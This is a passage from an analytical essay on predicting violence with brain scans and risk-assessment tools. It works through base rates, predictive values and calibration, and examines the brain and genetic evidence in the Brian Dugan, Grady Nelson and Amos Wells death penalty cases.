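Research on brain activity in this age group is less settled. *Youth with conduct problems may have diminished activity in brain areas* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a review of 23 studies in which young people with conduct problems generally had less activity in the amygdala and temporal cortex, especially when looking at upsetting pictures. But *Psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits in adolescence* (Nelson Aguiar, Vitacco and colleagues, 2023) describes imaging findings on callous and psychopathic traits as inconsistent.

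### Homicide suspects in Nanjing

*Reduced amygdala and lateral orbitofrontal volumes in pre-trial murderers*, by Adrian Raine, Jules Dugré and colleagues, compares the average brain volumes of two groups. In July 2026 newspapers covered the study, reporting that University of Pennsylvania researchers had found differences in the brains of killers. The researchers had not developed a test to identify killers, but AiF's headline, *Ученые научились выявлять хладнокровных убийц при помощи одного анализа* (2026), translates as "Scientists have learned to identify cold-blooded killers with a single test".

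*Cold-blooded planning of a murder is linked to reduced amygdala volume* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which researchers scanned the brains of 37 people awaiting trial for murder in China's Jiangsu province and 50 people from the same community with no history of offending. Most earlier studies had scanned convicted murderers after years in prison, which can itself alter the brain. In this study, the scans typically took place a few months after the killing.

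On average, the suspects' amygdalas were 5.9% smaller than those of the controls, and the outer part of their orbitofrontal cortex was 4.9% smaller. The researchers had not predicted the orbitofrontal difference. Suspects who had planned the killing had amygdalas 14.3% smaller than those of suspects who had mostly acted on impulse. Many of the suspects had schizophrenia, but higher psychopathy scores were associated with a smaller amygdala in those with and without it.

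The differences between the groups disappeared when the researchers adjusted for psychopathy scores, so Raine's statement to Dolan that "murderers have a different brain structure to the rest of us" is too strong. Law-abiding controls with more callous traits also tended to have a smaller left amygdala. The scans may therefore reflect a personality trait that is more common among the suspects but shared by many harmless people. The link to psychopathy may not extend to severe cases, because scores in the sample were fairly low.

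Raine also said that nobody had studied brain structure in murder suspects before trial. But Lam, Yang and colleagues had examined people accused of homicide in *Psychopathy Moderates the Relationship between Orbitofrontal and Striatal Alterations and Violence* (2017), and three of those researchers also worked on the 2026 paper. Deming and colleagues counted six tests of psychopathy and ventromedial gray matter in the 2017 study, all of them null.

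### From a group difference to an individual test

The two groups overlap a great deal because a 5.9% difference between averages is small relative to the variation in amygdala size among healthy people. If the standard deviation is about 12% of the average, which is plausible, the difference corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64. A cutoff halfway between the two averages would flag about 22 of the 37 suspects and 20 of the 50 controls. A larger study would measure the difference more precisely but would not reduce the overlap.

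The comparison was also easier than any a court or hospital would face. A parole board must predict which people with violent records will be violent again, rather than tell murder suspects from neighbors who have never broken the law. People with such records probably resemble one another in drug use, head injuries and psychopathic traits.

An earlier study of more than 800 prisoners addressed that problem more directly by comparing men who had committed homicide with other offenders. The researchers, including Kiehl, said they couldn't tell whether reduced gray matter had contributed to the killings, according to the University of Chicago. Kiehl and the neuroscientist Jean Decety began following a large group of very high-risk boys into adulthood to find out whether the same brain regions predict homicide.

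## How rare danger turns an accurate test into many false alarms

In the Nanjing study, 37 of the 87 people were murder suspects, so even with a weak test such as the amygdala cutoff, just over half of the people flagged would be suspects. If only 1% of the people scanned were suspects, only 1.5% of those flagged by the same cutoff would be suspects.

The published accuracy figures in the rearrest studies also come from groups in which reoffending was common. Between a third and just over half of the people in the New Mexico, Swedish and Rotterdam samples reoffended.

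### One test in four groups

A test's positive predictive value depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate. The correct alarms are the dangerous people multiplied by the sensitivity. The false alarms are the harmless people multiplied by the share of them that the test fails to clear. The positive predictive value is the correct alarms divided by all the alarms:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

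The table shows how a test with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity would perform in four groups of 1,000 people. The fractions are averages over many such groups.

| Base rate | Dangerous, flagged | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, cleared | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 300 | 100 | 150 | 450 | 67% |
| 10% | 75 | 25 | 225 | 675 | 25% |
| 1% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 247.5 | 742.5 | 2.9% |
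| 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 249.75 | 749.25 | 0.3% |

The false alarms level off at about 250 because almost everyone in the last two groups is harmless, and the test wrongly flags a quarter of harmless people. Meanwhile, the number of dangerous people shrinks toward zero. If a hospital detained everyone the test flagged, two of every three people detained from the first group would be dangerous, compared with one of every 334 from the last.

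Odds give the same results more quickly. Dividing the sensitivity by the false alarm rate (75% by 25%) gives a likelihood ratio of 3, so being flagged triples a person's odds of being dangerous. In the first group, the odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. In the third, they rise from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of 2.9%. The test would need a likelihood ratio of 99 for half the alarms in that group to be correct. If its sensitivity stayed at 75%, its specificity would have to be 99.2%.

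A likelihood ratio of 3 is realistic. Watts and colleagues found a pooled ratio of 3.1 for machine-learning models in psychiatry, with an average sensitivity and specificity of 73%. At Pollanen's base rate of 2% to 5% for violent rearrest before trial, only about 6% to 14% of the people such a model flagged would be rearrested for violence. Of the patients flagged by the Swedish blood-flow model, 73% reoffended, but 36% of all patients in that study did. In a group where 5% reoffended, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about 22% of the people it flagged.

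### Predictive values of existing tools

The main review of predictive values, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), covers nine widely used tools, 73 samples and almost 25,000 people in 13 countries. The researchers asked the original teams for unpublished counts of correct and incorrect forecasts, which covered about 60% of the people in the analysis.

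A newer study, *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023), tested OxRec, a 14-item tool that Oxford researchers developed with Swedish data, on 1,770 people released into the Thames Valley police area. For each group, the table compares the share of all people who offended with the share of flagged people who offended. The figures from the 2012 review are medians across samples.

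| Tool | Outcome | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence tools, 2012 review | Violent offense | 32% | 41% |
| Sexual offending tools, 2012 review | Sexual offense | 17% | 23% |
| General tools, 2012 review | Any offense | 28% | 52% |
| OxRec, flagged at 30% risk | Violence within one year | 31% | 45% |
| OxRec, flagged at 40% risk | Violence within two years | 43% | 56% |

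In the 2012 review, people flagged by a violence tool had about a two-fifths chance of being violent, only slightly higher than the one-third chance in the whole group. This is mainly because Fazel, Singh and colleagues counted everyone at moderate or high risk as flagged, which gave a sensitivity of 92% but a specificity of 36%. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 32%, such a tool would flag about 730, of whom 435 would not go on to be violent.

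The tools were better at identifying people at low risk. Of those rated low risk for violence, 91% did not offend violently, so the researchers calculated that a hospital could discharge about ten such people before one committed a violent act. They suggested using the tools to screen out low-risk people, and concluded that a score should not be the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release.

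These tools have AUCs of 0.66 to 0.74, within the range for the Framingham score that doctors use to predict heart disease, so they are not unusually bad by medical standards. But their false alarms can keep someone locked up, which is worse than the unnecessary prescription that may follow a false alarm about heart disease. At the two-year cutoff, OxRec wrongly flagged 46% of the people who did not reoffend violently. Beaudry and colleagues consider that rate tolerable if the result is extra treatment or support.

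### Calibration and the choice of cutoff

OxRec's AUC in England was 0.71, about as good as these tools get, but its predicted risks were far too low at first. People reoffended at two to three times the predicted rate, so someone with a real risk of 40% would have received a forecast of 13% to 20%.

This kind of error doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives four people risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and a programming mistake then halves all four. The AUC stays the same because the order does. But a hospital that flags anyone with a risk above 25% would now flag none of the four instead of two.

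Beaudry and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the outcome they used. The Swedish developers had counted convictions, but the English data also included people whom the police only suspected of violence. By that broader measure, 43% of the English group reoffended violently within two years, compared with 21% of the Swedish group. The researchers then recalibrated the tool by raising the baseline risk and rescaling the scores, and its predictions matched the outcomes well. But they checked the match on the same 1,770 people they had used to recalibrate the tool, so the new version still needs testing on people released later or elsewhere.

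Researchers often recalibrate a tool when they use it in a new place. They also had to recalibrate OxRec in the Netherlands, according to *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, which covers more than 15,000 people. A brain-based model would need recalibration too. A model fitted to New Mexico prisoners, about half of whom were rearrested, would overstate the risk in a group where rearrest is rarer, even if it ranked people correctly.

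Even a well-calibrated tool needs a cutoff, and the AUC only summarizes performance across all cutoffs. Sivak and colleagues report results for FoVOx, the Swedish hospital checklist, at two of them. Over two years, a cutoff of 5% risk had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 35%, while a cutoff of 20% had a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 93%. Ogonah and colleagues cite a violent reconviction rate of about 12% within two years of discharge. At that rate, 120 of every 1,000 patients would reoffend. The lower cutoff would correctly flag 108 of them but wrongly flag 572 other patients. The higher cutoff would wrongly flag only 62 but miss 94 of the 120.

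Researchers rarely publish the figures needed to make this choice. Of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, nine gave sensitivity, specificity or predictive values, and only one, a study of FoVOx, reported calibration. In *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, Singh, Fazel and colleagues found that the rate of violence among people labeled high risk was uncertain and often missing from published studies. A judge who hears that a defendant is "high risk" may therefore be unable to tell whether 20% or 70% of people with that label become violent.

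### What a fair test of a new measure needs

When researchers add a brain scan to a checklist and report a higher AUC, the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline they used. That baseline should be the best forecast available without the scan, and it has to include criminal history. Otherwise, the scan may seem to add information that was already in the person's file.

In *Predicting Offenders' Institutional Misconduct and Recidivism*, Hausam, Lehmann and Dahle (2018) asked officers in Berlin prisons to rate how often inmates were hostile, deceitful, self-important and so on. The ratings improved on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, an established checklist that covers criminal history, in predicting violent reoffending. However, the police had accused only 14 of the 110 released men of a new violent crime, too few for a reliable estimate. If the result holds up, a brain scan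 should have to improve on such ratings as well as the checklist, since officers can rate inmates without any equipment.

A fair comparison also requires evaluating both models on the same people. Sivak and colleagues updated FoVOx with new predictors, such as personality disorder and treatment with the drug clozapine, and report an AUC of 0.77 for the new version, compared with 0.69 to 0.71 for the old one. But they tested the old version on 767 patients and built the new one on 906, including some discharged years earlier, so part of the difference in AUC may come from differences between the patients.

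The researchers also didn't test the new version on an outside sample. The original FoVOx also scored 0.77 in the data its developers used to build it, but only about 0.70 in later patients, and the update's score could drop in the same way. On another measure of ranking, which the researchers corrected for overfitting, the new version scored 0.72 and the old one 0.69. That gain of about 0.03 is probably a better guide to how much the update improves prediction.

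The measurements must also come before the outcome. In *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*, Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2015) followed 409 people who had left secure hospitals in England and Wales. Staff information about each patient's current state, such as violent thoughts and unstable behavior, had an AUC of 0.67 for violence in the next six months. The AUC was 0.82 for violence in the same six months that the information covered. The researchers prefer this same-period analysis for finding causes to treat, but it isn't a forecast, because some of the violence may have come before the behavior staff described.

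Researchers should count how many decisions the new measure would change. Suppose 25 patients are due for release, five of them will be violent, and the hospital can keep only the five with the highest scores. The checklist ranks the violent patients 1st, 3rd, 10th, 14th and 17th, which gives an AUC of 0.70.

If adding a scan moves the last three violent patients up to 7th, 10th and 14th, the AUC rises to 0.80, which would be remarkable in this field. But the hospital would still keep the same five patients, two violent and three not, and release the other three violent ones. If it had room for seven, the scan would lead it to keep one more violent patient and release one more harmless one. The scan improves the ranking mostly among patients the hospital would have released anyway.

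The reverse is also possible, since a small rise in AUC could come entirely from people near the cutoff. Researchers can check this by reporting how many reoffenders and non-reoffenders cross the cutoff when they add the scan.

### From a group's rate to one person's risk

A judge has to decide about one defendant, but the evidence comes from groups. *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014) distinguishes framework evidence, which describes a general pattern, from diagnostic evidence, which applies the pattern to a particular case. For example, an expert might be able to show that a chemical causes leukemia but not whether it caused one patient's leukemia.

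The finding that 56% of the people OxRec flagged were violent within two years is framework evidence. Testimony that a particular prisoner is dangerous is diagnostic evidence, and it needs more support, such as evidence that the tool works for people like him. Faigman and colleagues argue that courts should apply different standards for admitting the two kinds of testimony.

Some psychologists doubt that a tool can give even a useful probability for one person. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, defended their analysis of how precisely such tools, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, estimate individual risk. The guide sorts patients into nine categories, and 55% of the 74 patients in the seventh were violent again within ten years. A standard formula gives 44% to 66% as the range of true rates compatible with that result. To get a range for a single patient, Hart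 and colleagues entered a group size of one into the same formula, which gave 7% to 96%. They concluded that individual risk estimates were virtually meaningless.

This use of the formula is hard to defend. The formula takes the number of people observed and the share of them who reoffended. A single person either reoffends or doesn't, so the share for one person can't be 55%. The evidence about the rate still comes from the 74 patients, whether the prediction is for one new patient or a hundred.

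Mossman (2015) objects in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* that people estimate risks to decide what to do, and they can do that without being certain of the outcome. Mossman imagines two sisters betting on pennies from nine jars. In each jar, the share of pennies from the Denver mint matches the rate of violence in one of the tool's nine categories. A ticket pays $1 if the next penny is from Denver. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, one sister estimates the Denver share at about 17%, so she considers 17 cents a fair price. She would be foolish to pay 50 cents, even though she can't tell where the next penny will come from. More draws would improve her estimate of the share but wouldn't make the next penny easier to predict.

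Hart and Cooke later fitted a four-item model to 90 sex offenders, a more conventional method that is easier to justify, and again got very wide ranges for individuals. But much of that width probably comes from having only 90 offenders, and the ranges would be narrower in a sample of thousands.

Mossman has the better argument about the mathematics, but an individual estimate can still be wrong for other reasons. The second sister knows that the Denver share changed steadily each year, so she uses the draws from all nine jars and would gladly pay 17 cents for the ticket. Both sisters reason sensibly from the same draws but reach different probabilities. Similarly, a prisoner belongs to many groups, such as 25-year-olds, burglars and people with low anterior cingulate activity, each with its own rate of reoffending. Mossman also accepts that rates from one time and place may not apply in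 another. The English test of OxRec shows how large that error can be, and a narrow confidence interval around the Swedish rates would not have revealed it.

### Looking for rare attackers

These problems are worst when predicting who might carry out a mass attack. The UK Government Office for Science's *Current evidence around the cause of violence-fixated individuals*, published in September 2026, summarizes an expert meeting held in March 2025. The term covers people fixated on violence who may intend to commit it but have no clear ideology. The experts said that each case is unique and that the same risk factors combine differently from person to person, which makes such people harder to identify for systems like Prevent, Britain's program for diverting people from terrorism.

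The risk factors listed in the summary, including childhood trauma, grievances, mental illness and time spent online, are also common among people who never attack anyone. An FBI study cited there found that 25% of active shooters had a diagnosed mental illness, but the FBI warned against treating this as a predictor. If 20% of the general population had a diagnosis, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.25, so a diagnosis would raise a person's estimated risk from one in a million to 1.25 in a million. The summary also mentions emerging evidence on brain injury and brain development, but describes the possible delayed effects of early injuries as poorly understood. It recommends better data sharing and properly funded cooperation between agencies.

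Even among people already reported as worrying, a test like the one in the table would produce mostly false alarms. Rights & Security International's *The (lack of) relationship between autism and violence* reports that 8,778 people were referred to Prevent in the year to March 2025. Nobody knows how many of them would have attacked someone. If ten would have, the test would flag seven or eight of them, along with about 2,190 others.

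It is also unclear who belongs in the group. *Mixed, unclear, unstable extremism* (Tibby, 2026) describes a similar category that the New Zealand police use. People in it had no common motive or pattern of behavior, and more than half left the category within a year as officers learned more about them. Tibby regards the label as an administrative tool rather than a type of extremist. Researchers can't calculate a stable base rate for a group whose membership changes that quickly, and a brain measure that fitted its members one year might not fit them the next.

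Rarity also makes a test expensive to validate. Guidelines cited by Beaudry and colleagues recommend at least 100 outcome events for a validation study. Researchers can expect that many from about 230 people if the base rate is 43%, but they would need about 100,000 people if it is 0.1%. Marek and colleagues quote a price of $1,000 per hour of scanning, so scanning 100,000 people for an hour each would cost about $100 million.

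## Brian Dugan's brain scan at a death penalty hearing

In November 2009, a jury in suburban Chicago had to choose between death and life in prison for Brian Dugan, who had pleaded guilty to murdering a ten-year-old girl. Kent Kiehl, who was already scanning prisoners in New Mexico, testified for the defense that Dugan's brain was abnormal. Kiehl was trying to explain a crime Dugan had committed 26 years earlier, not to forecast future behavior, and the defense lawyers hoped the explanation would make Dugan seem less to blame.

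Lawyers had used brain scans in court before. Pacific Standard's *A Mind of Crime* mentions John Hinckley Jr., who shot President Reagan. In 1982 a jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity after his lawyers presented X-ray scans showing unusually large fluid-filled spaces in his brain. About a decade later, New York prosecutors let Herbert Weinstein, who had strangled his wife, plead guilty to manslaughter soon after a judge admitted some evidence about a cyst in his brain. But Dugan's hearing was believed to be the first to include fMRI evidence, according to Stanford Law School's *Courtroom First* (2009).

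### The murder and the guilty plea

Dugan abducted, raped and killed Jeanine Nicarico of Naperville, Illinois, on February 25, 1983. He killed a nurse the next year and a seven-year-old girl the year after, and pleaded guilty to those two murders in return for life sentences. Late in 1985 he told his lawyer that he had also killed Nicarico. By then two other men, Rolando Cruz and Alejandro Hernandez, were on death row for her murder, and prosecutors discounted the confession. Cruz was acquitted in 1995, at his third trial, after a police witness took back earlier testimony. Improved DNA tests later tied Dugan to the crime. A grand jury indicted him in 2005, and he pleaded guilty in July 2009.

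The plea meant that neither Dugan's guilt nor his sanity was in dispute. The jury found him eligible for execution and then had to weigh the crime against anything that counted in his favor. According to the Daily Herald's *Wired wrong?*, the defense relied partly on the plea and on the 1985 confession, which might have freed two innocent men. It also argued that Dugan had suffered from an "extreme mental or emotional disturbance" and called Kiehl and two other experts to support this.

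### The checklist and the scan

Kiehl interviewed Dugan for several hours, read his file and scored him on the PCL-R. Pacific Standard and the Daily Herald's *Strange mind of a killer*, which reported the testimony that week, both give the score as 37 out of 40. Kiehl later put it at about 38.5 in NPR's *Inside A Psychopath's Brain* (2011), and some later accounts repeat that number, but the jury probably heard 37. Both scores are above the usual diagnostic threshold of 30 and the average prisoner's score, which is between 22 and 25.

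On September 5, 2009, Kiehl scanned Dugan at Northwestern University. Dugan looked at three kinds of pictures and rated how wrong each one was. 虎嗅网's *脑科学证据在死刑案中应用20年遭质疑* (2026), a Chinese article about Kiehl's court work, gives an example of each kind: hooded Ku Klux Klan members burning a cross (a moral violation), a car on fire (upsetting but not clearly anyone's fault), and students around laboratory equipment (neutral). Comparing the first two kinds should separate a response to wrongdoing from a response to anything unpleasant.

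Dugan's ratings were much like anyone else's, but Kiehl claimed that as he made them, brain regions that process emotion and restraint did not respond as they do in other people. Kiehl also told the jury that Dugan had unusually little gray matter in the paralimbic system, the ring of regions central to Kiehl's theory of psychopathy, and showed a brain diagram with X's marking where it was low. Later reviews found little consistent support for that theory.

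The scan added very little to the diagnosis. Prosecutors already agreed that Dugan was an extreme psychopath, and Kiehl had diagnosed him from an interview and a file. In a comment on Stanford Law School's *Neuroscience and Sentencing* (2009), the law professor Henry Greely asked whether fMRI was as good as the checklist at diagnosing psychopathy, or whether it helped the defense by making the condition seem more real than the answers to 20 questions would. To answer the first question, Kiehl would have needed figures for the scan's sensitivity and specificity in detecting psychopathy among prisoners.

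### Whether a missing emotion lessens blame

The defense argued that emotion normally helps stop people from acting on violent impulses, but that Dugan's brain did not supply that emotion. Since he did not choose to have such a brain, the defense reasoned, he deserved less punishment than someone who felt the restraint and overrode it. Kiehl told the jury that psychopaths make choices, but "those choices aren't necessarily informed by emotions like ours are."

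Outside court, Kiehl compared psychopathy to an intellectual disability. The US Supreme Court has barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities since 2002, partly because it considers them less culpable. Dugan's IQ was above 140, but Kiehl suggested that a psychopath might have the emotional capacity of a young child. He asked why an intellectual deficit should spare a person's life but an emotional one should not. He also told Pacific Standard that punishing a psychopath was like punishing someone with dyslexia for failing to read Faulkner.

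The dyslexia comparison is weak. A person with dyslexia tries to read and fails, whereas Dugan could tell right from wrong when asked. The comparison with intellectual disability is better, but courts identify it with tests of reasoning and everyday functioning that have been checked on large populations. Nobody has an equivalent test of emotional capacity with an agreed cutoff, and one man's fMRI scan can't serve as one.

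Joseph Birkett, the lead prosecutor, argued that Dugan knew exactly what he was doing. The legal scholar Stephen Morse makes a more general version of this objection. He argues that the law requires only that people be generally able to understand and follow rules, and that an expert who describes a brain abnormality still has to show how it bears on that ability. The forensic psychologist Steven Erickson, whom 虎嗅网 quotes, points out that alcoholics also have abnormal brains, but courts still punish them when they drive drunk and kill someone.

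These are strong arguments against acquitting a psychopath, but nobody was asking the jury to acquit Dugan. A juror could hold him fully responsible in law and still think a man born without a conscience deserves prison rather than death. Another could think the lack of conscience makes him worse. Even a flawless scan would not settle that moral disagreement.

### The reply that the scan came 26 years too late

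The prosecution called Jonathan Brodie, a psychiatrist at New York University, who praised the technical quality of the scans but considered them irrelevant. In ScienceInsider's *fMRI Evidence Used in Murder Sentencing* (2009), Brodie said that using a 2009 scan to show what Dugan was thinking in 1983 "could hardly be more silly." Birkett added that Dugan's brain had probably changed between the ages of 26 and 53.

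Kiehl accepted that he could not show how Dugan's brain had looked at the time of the crime. But he told Pacific Standard that brains looked the same at younger and older ages in the thousand inmates his team had scanned, which suggested that Dugan's brain had looked as it did in the scan in 1983 and even when he was five. His team had not been scanning for long enough to follow anyone for 26 years, so his claim must rest mainly on comparing younger men with older ones, which can miss changes within a person. Kiehl's later brain-age study also counts against the claim, because it relied on differences in gray matter between younger and older offenders.

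Dugan had also spent 24 of the 26 years in prison. Kelly Lowenberg, who wrote the Stanford post, notes that imprisonment and a psychopathic way of life could have altered his brain. This is less of a problem for the checklist, because the examiner can use records from 1983. Dugan's file could support the claim that he was a psychopath then, but no record could show what his brain looked like.

Brodie also objected that many people might have similar scans without ever raping or killing anyone, and even a scan from the week of the murder would not have answered this. The neuroscientist James Fallon, for example, was sorting unlabeled scans for a study when he noticed one that looked typical of a psychopath and found that it was his own. Kiehl's argument depends on how common such scans are among law-abiding people, which an anecdote can't establish. In Faigman and colleagues' terms, an average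 difference between psychopaths and other prisoners is only framework evidence, and Kiehl needed diagnostic evidence to explain one man's act.

### The verdict

The jurors took the psychiatric evidence seriously enough to ask for transcripts of the testimony from Kiehl and the other defense experts. On November 10, after deliberating for about five hours, they told the judge they had decided. They had signed a form showing ten votes for death and two for life. A death sentence required all 12 votes, so Dugan would have received life in prison. But the jurors asked for more time before the judge announced the result. He kept them secluded overnight, and the next day, after about ten total hours of deliberation, they voted unanimously for death.

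Greely had read that some people saw the ten hours as a partial victory for the defense, because they had expected a death sentence without much hesitation. It is unclear whether the scan led to the two votes for life, because those jurors had also heard about the guilty plea and the early confession, and two other experts had testified about Dugan's mental state. Birkett thought Brodie's testimony "hit it out of the park".

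Illinois abolished the death penalty in 2011, and the governor commuted Dugan's sentence to life in prison. The defense had cost nearly $1 million by the time of the verdict, according to Kiehl.

### Rules for admitting scientific evidence

American courts use two main tests for scientific testimony. Under the older one, from *Frye v. United States* (1923), the judge considers whether experts in the field generally accept the method. Under the newer one, from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge also considers whether scientists have tested and reviewed the method, its known error rate, and whether standards govern its use. Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert* or something close to it, but Illinois follows *Frye*. Under either test, a judge can also exclude evidence that would mislead a jury more than it would help.

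Courts restrict evidence less when a jury is deciding on a death sentence. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the jury or judge must be free to consider any aspect of a defendant's character or record, or of the crime, that might justify a lesser sentence. The law professor Robert Weisberg, quoted in Lowenberg's post, describes this as a constitutional right to offer "just about anything that could be characterized as mitigating evidence." The rationale is that the state should not execute someone because a rule of evidence kept the jury from hearing a reason for mercy. Courts may therefore admit evidence at sentencing from a method that is too new to be used in deciding guilt.

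The Daily Herald's *Judge to decide whether Dugan jury will hear controversial science* reports that Birkett called Kiehl's research a hypothesis that was "not ready for prime time", and that the defense replied that prosecutors could expose any weakness in cross-examination. After a hearing without the jury, Judge George Bakalis let Kiehl testify and use general diagrams but barred the color images of Dugan's brain activity. Defense lawyer Steven Greenberg objected that jurors had seen gruesome photographs of the crime scene but could not see "a picture with a few blue marks". He planned to make the ruling a central issue on appeal.

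Barring the images was reasonable because a juror could easily mistake the colors in an fMRI image for visible damage. The colors mark places where a statistical test passed a threshold the researcher chose. But the ruling did not solve the larger problem, because Kiehl could still tell the jury that Dugan's brain was not normal.

In *Bad Dog, New Tricks*, Houck argues that courts are admitting this evidence before it has been properly examined. Courts came to rely routinely on DNA typing only after years of argument over population statistics, laboratory testing and error rates, whereas brain scans for psychopathy reached a jury because a defense lawyer invited a scientist to testify. Kiehl told Pacific Standard that fMRI was undergoing more rigorous testing than fingerprint or blood-spatter analysis ever had. That may be true, but Houck counts fingerprints among the methods that courts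 accepted too early, and says that only wrongful convictions forced a proper examination of such methods.

### Grady Nelson in Florida

A year after Dugan's hearing, brain evidence probably did save a defendant from a death sentence. Grady Nelson had murdered his wife in Miami in 2005, stabbing her dozens of times, and attacked her children. At his sentencing hearing in December 2010, his lawyers presented quantitative EEG, in which software compares a person's brain waves with those of a reference group. Their expert testified that Nelson's frontal lobes were abnormal. The jury split six to six, which meant life in prison.

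Two jurors told the Miami Herald afterward that the EEG evidence had persuaded them to vote for a life sentence. In Florida at that time, seven votes were enough to recommend death, so either juror could have changed the outcome. Their accounts are more direct evidence of an effect than anything in Dugan's case, although jurors don't always know what influenced them.

Nelson's evidence was not obviously better than Dugan's. The American Academy of Neurology had advised in 1997 against using quantitative EEG in court, because the results depend heavily on technical choices and false positives are common. Nelson's tests also came years after the murder, so Brodie's objection about timing would have applied to them.

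### How often courts hear such evidence

Greely and the law professor Nita Farahany found more than 2,800 US judicial opinions from 2005 to 2015 that discussed neuroscience evidence offered by criminal defendants, according to 虎嗅网. Farahany had earlier counted 1,585 from 2005 to 2012. If both counts used the same criteria, the average rose from about 200 opinions a year in 2005 to 2012 to about 400 a year in 2013 to 2015.

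These are opinions, not cases, although the summary at the top of the Chinese article confuses the two. One death sentence can produce several opinions as it moves through the appeals courts, but most trials produce no written opinion, and neither does a plea bargain. Kiehl told Pacific Standard that about half a dozen prominent attorneys had asked him to scan psychopathic clients in the hope that prosecutors would drop the death penalty. Any cases in which this worked would be missing from a count of opinions.

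Few of the opinions involved anything like Dugan's fMRI scan. Defendants relied much more on psychological tests of memory and reasoning and on histories of head injury, and many argued on appeal that their trial lawyers should have looked for brain damage. Most of them lost, though a sizable minority won something, such as a new hearing. An appeals court may rule for a defendant because of a lawyer's mistake without accepting any claim about the brain.

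Courts in countries without the death penalty also hear this kind of evidence. Paul Catley and Lisa Claydon found 204 reported appeal cases in England and Wales from 2005 to 2012 in which defendants had used neuroscience, sometimes successfully, to challenge a conviction or sentence. In Canada, Jennifer Chandler found that the evidence mostly concerned brain injury and exposure to alcohol before birth, and that functional scans were rare. De Kogel and Westgeest collected 231 Dutch cases from 2000 to 2012. Dutch judges can find a defendant partly responsible and combine a shorter prison term with compulsory treatment in a secure hospital. They can extend the treatment while the person remains dangerous, so a defendant who proves a brain abnormality may be confined for longer overall.

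### The Guardian investigation

On June 23, 2026, the Guardian published an investigation of Kiehl's research and court work by the journalist Sarah Hopkins, under a headline about whether his "disputed science" had put a man on death row. The North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services lists the article among its resources for defense lawyers. Hopkins had covered much of the same material in her master's thesis at MIT, which was based partly on three long phone interviews with Kiehl.

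According to 虎嗅网's account of the Guardian article, Kiehl and his wife founded Mindset, a company that sells brain scans and genetic tests to defense lawyers and has worked on more than 200 death penalty cases. Kiehl told the Guardian that his wife runs the company because he would have too many conflicts of interest. He still has a conflict, since his household gains when courts accept brain evidence. The failed attempts to repeat his findings are a much better reason to doubt them than this conflict, which doesn't make them wrong.

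In *Kent Kiehl's Search for the Criminal Brain*, Hopkins (2024) also questions how Kiehl presents his work. Kiehl told Hopkins that he had lectured to "probably every federal judge in America" on how to tell good neuroscience from bad. He later called this an overstatement but said he had lectured to thousands of federal judges, although there are only 890 federal judgeships. Morse attended many of the lectures and says Kiehl constantly overstated what neuroscience could offer the law and dismissed criticism. Eyal Aharoni, who led the 2013 rearrest study, describes Kiehl's public statements as a kind of marketing that helps the field win funding.

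American prisons hold disproportionate numbers of Black, Latino and Native American people and of people from poor backgrounds. The sociologist Oliver Rollins says the research can't account for the racism and poverty behind this. Kiehl told Hopkins that the justice system is biased by class but not by race. Hopkins points out that in Ohio, the state Kiehl used as an example, Black people are more than five times as likely as white people to be in prison. Rollins's objection also applies to evidence like Dugan's, because a difference between prisoners and other people may partly reflect who goes to prison.

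Kiehl defends his work by saying that it passes peer review and ethical review and has public funding. It has received more than $30 million from the National Institutes of Health since 2005. In their 2018 review, Poldrack and colleagues credited Kiehl's group with unusually large samples for the field, according to 虎嗅网, but questioned how much the scans add to predictions. Kiehl called the errors behind the retracted corpus callosum paper "an honest mistake" by a student who had not used the data properly. Houck considers the retraction a normal part of science, but objects that lawyers were using the field's claims in death penalty cases while researchers were still working out whether they were true. Houck also points out that prosecutors can use the same brain findings to argue that a defendant will always be dangerous, much as the genetic evidence in Amos Wells's Texas trial worked against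 him.

Kiehl still thinks a model using brain scans would "probably" predict reoffending better than current methods. Satrajit Ghosh, a neuroscientist at MIT, told Hopkins that predicting one person's behavior from a scan is "extreme sci-fi" for now, and that fMRI cannot directly reveal anything about human behavior. When Hopkins raised the point about fMRI with Kiehl, Kiehl said, "I don't disagree," and acknowledged that it was the scientific consensus.

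## Amos Wells and the MAOA gene

In November 2016 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, sentenced Amos Wells to death. William Bernet, a psychiatrist testifying for the defense, had told the jurors that Wells's genes and childhood made him about four and a half times as likely as a typical person to be violent. The defense lawyers argued that this was a reason for mercy, since nobody chooses their genes, but prosecutors used it as proof that Wells was dangerous, which the jury had to find before it could impose a death sentence.

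### Two questions for the jury

On July 1, 2013, Wells shot and killed his pregnant girlfriend, Chanice Reed, along with her mother and her ten-year-old brother, after Reed had not answered his calls. The unborn child also died. Wells went to the police about an hour later and eventually confessed.

Wells's appeal lawyers describe the sentencing hearing in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Anders, Wright and colleagues, 2025). Jurors had to decide whether prosecutors had proved, beyond a reasonable doubt, a "probability" that Wells would commit violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. If they all agreed that prosecutors had, they then had to decide whether anything about him or his background justified life without parole instead of death. The trial judge did not let the defense suggest that "probability" meant a chance above 50%; it only had to be more than a possibility.

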